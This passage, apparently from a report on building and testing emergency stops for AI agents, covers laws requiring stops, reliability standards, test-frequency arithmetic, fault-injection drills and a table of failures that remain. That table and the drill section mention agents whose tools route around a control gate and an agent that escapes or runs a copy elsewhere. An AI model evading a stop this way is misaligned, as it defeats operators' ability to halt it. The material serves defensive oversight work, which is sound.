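Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies written mainly to govern AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the European act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service or withdrawing the right to use it.

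None of the forty measures fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. One of the Chinese measures partly covers preservation by requiring a provider that stops its service because of a major security threat to store the records. Perez concedes that his list is probably incomplete, and he left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes.

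Company policies do little to fill this gap. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use for their most advanced models include commitments to delay or withhold a model, but none requires that a model be designed so that it can be interrupted while running. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 comes closest to the stated time in the halt clause. It requires developers to describe how they can turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every endpoint, but it assumes that a way to turn them off already exists.

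That assumption is doubtful for agents. Perez's incident data include 35 cases in which nobody could stop an agentic system because either the technology or the legal authority was missing. The technology was missing in 30. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, while most of the others involved vehicles and robots. Perez calls this breakdown exploratory, but it suggests that a legal power to order a stop will achieve little if the operator has never built and tested one.

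### How machine builders rate reliability

A stop that passes its tests today may fail next month. Under ISO 13849-1, machine builders rate the reliability of a safety function by performance level, from *a* (the lowest) to *e*. The level depends partly on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning in a way that would keep it from working when needed. For an admission gate, a bug that skips the check for a stop is a dangerous failure, while a crash that blocks every payment is a safe but expensive one.

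ISO's emergency stop standard requires at least performance level *c*, which means the function averages fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or fewer than one in about 38 years of continuous operation. The designer must also show that the circuit has a suitable structure, that it detects enough of its own faults and, in designs with two channels, that a single cause is unlikely to disable both.

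An emergency stop may go unused for months, so a fault can stay hidden until somebody presses the button. The chance that the stop has a hidden fault depends on how often the company tests it. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate *λ*, and the company tests the stop every *T* years, finding and repairing every fault. At time *t* after the last test, the chance that a fault is present is 1 − exp(−*λt*), which is close to *λt* when *λt* is small. This chance rises from zero just after a test to about *λT* just before the next one, and averages about *λT*/2.

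With one hidden fault every two years, *λ* is 0.5.

| Time between tests | *λT*/2 | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One month | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One year | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The stop fails in about one emergency in 50 with monthly tests, and in about one in five with yearly tests. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four reliability classes for rarely needed functions. The lowest class allows a failure rate between one in 100 and one in 10 emergencies. A stop with this fault rate could meet that class with monthly tests but not with yearly ones.

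The formula assumes the test finds every fault. Suppose the test misses a tenth of them because it never tries one of the tools, and the system runs for three years before somebody rebuilds it. The faults the test can find contribute about 0.02 to the average chance of failure, and those it can't find contribute about 0.07. Adding the missing tool to the monthly test would help far more than running the same test every week.

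### Why the rate is hard to know for software

Brakes wear out gradually, and their makers can measure how long thousands of them last. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults mostly come from changes, such as a new tool without a wrapper or a revised network rule. A fault in one copy of the gate is usually in all of them. A company that changes its agent every week has no constant failure rate *λ* to measure, because last month's results came from a different system.

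Testing alone would take too long to establish a low failure rate. To be 95% confident that a stop fails less than once in a hundred presses, the company would need 299 successful tests in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. At one test a week, that would take nearly six years, during which the software would go through some 300 versions. An automatic test could press the button 299 times in an afternoon, but if every press took place under the same conditions, the results would be little evidence of how the stop performs during a network fault.

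Testing after every change makes more sense than estimating a rate. If the company releases a new version every week, 0.5 faults a year means roughly one release in a hundred breaks the stop. Running the five tests before each release, and blocking any version that fails, catches every fault those tests can reveal. Some changes happen outside the company, such as when the bank alters its interface or a certificate expires, so the live system still needs a monthly test.

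### Drills and fault injection

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random. The useful faults for testing a stop are those likely to accompany a real emergency.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The network fails as the operator presses the button | The panel shows the stop as unconfirmed, and the agent's lease runs out |
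| The gate's disk is full | The gate refuses every action because it can't record its decisions |
| The panel's clock is two minutes slow | The gate still accepts the signed order and raises a warning |
| The bank replies a minute late | The report changes the payment from "unknown" to "done" |
| A tool contacts the bank directly | The network refuses the connection |

A slow clock on the panel that sends stop orders is easy to overlook. It makes a new order look old, so the gate could reject a genuine order as a replay. Accepting orders up to five minutes old would be safer, because replaying one within that time would only repeat a stop that somebody had just ordered.

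The tests also need testing. The invoice company can insert an error on purpose, as Khan did with SoundGate. For example, it could remove the stop check from a copy of its gate and confirm that the halt test then fails. If the test still passes, it was not testing the gate.

A drill can show whether an employee will press the button, which none of the above does. Without telling the accounts department, someone sends a forged invoice from a supplier account that the company controls, and an observer records how long the staff take to notice, decide and act. If they need three minutes, the company should replace the one-minute estimate with that figure and either lengthen the hold on payments or add an automatic trigger. The drill should continue until somebody has read the report, settled the unknown payments and restarted the agent, because staff will have practised those steps least.

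Drills should use different scenarios because, as Feldgoise and colleagues observe, different incidents need different measures. Blocking an address or an account may be enough against a malicious customer, whereas an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several organisations to act together. A second drill could therefore start with a call from a supplier about strange e-mails and require staff to reach the bank and the model's provider using the phone numbers on their list. A third could begin with the provider withdrawing the model on a government order, so that staff have to pay the day's urgent invoices by hand.

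Practice seems to matter, since Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let an agent take more actions without approval but also interrupt it more often. They also report warnings from Anthropic and the search company Perplexity that people who see too many approval requests begin to approve them without looking. Weekly drills can cause similar fatigue. Two or three unannounced drills a year are probably enough for a small department, provided one takes place at the busy end of a month and one outside office hours.

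A drill on the live system can itself cause harm, so the first drill should involve a single worker at a quiet time. The real stop must stay available throughout, in case a real emergency occurs and everyone mistakes it for part of the drill.

### Failures that remain

A company that meets all five clauses on the day of the test can still face the failures below. Some don't violate any clause, because they concern things no stop can guarantee.

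| Cause | Clause broken | Would a test reveal it? | Best mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool has a route around the gate | Halt | Yes, if the test uses that tool | A closed network on which tools can reach only the gate |
| A helper or job is missing from the record of descent | Halt | Only if it is of a kind that the testers planted | A rule that the gate refuses any run it can't trace |
| The stop order can't reach the gate | Start and halt | Yes, with an injected network fault | A short lease on permission to pay |
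| The operator's login has expired | Start | Yes, in a drill late in a shift | A login that lasts the whole shift |
| The gate released an action just before the stop | None | Yes, with late replies from the test bank | A second check before sending, and a bank that accepts cancellations |
| The bank never gives a final answer | None | No, because it depends on the real bank | Idempotency keys and expiry times agreed in advance |
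| A restored backup has lost the stop | Hold | Yes, if the test includes a restore | A second copy of the stop record |
| A scheduler starts the agent under a new run number | Restart | Yes, if the test lasts a full cycle | A stop record for the whole agent |
| An update breaks the stop | Any | Yes, if the tests run before every release | Blocking releases that fail |
| Nobody notices the problem or presses the button | None | Partly, in an unannounced drill | A protective stop and a hold on payments |
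| A copy of the agent runs on somebody else's computer | None, because it is outside the scope | No | Bank credentials that never leave the gate |
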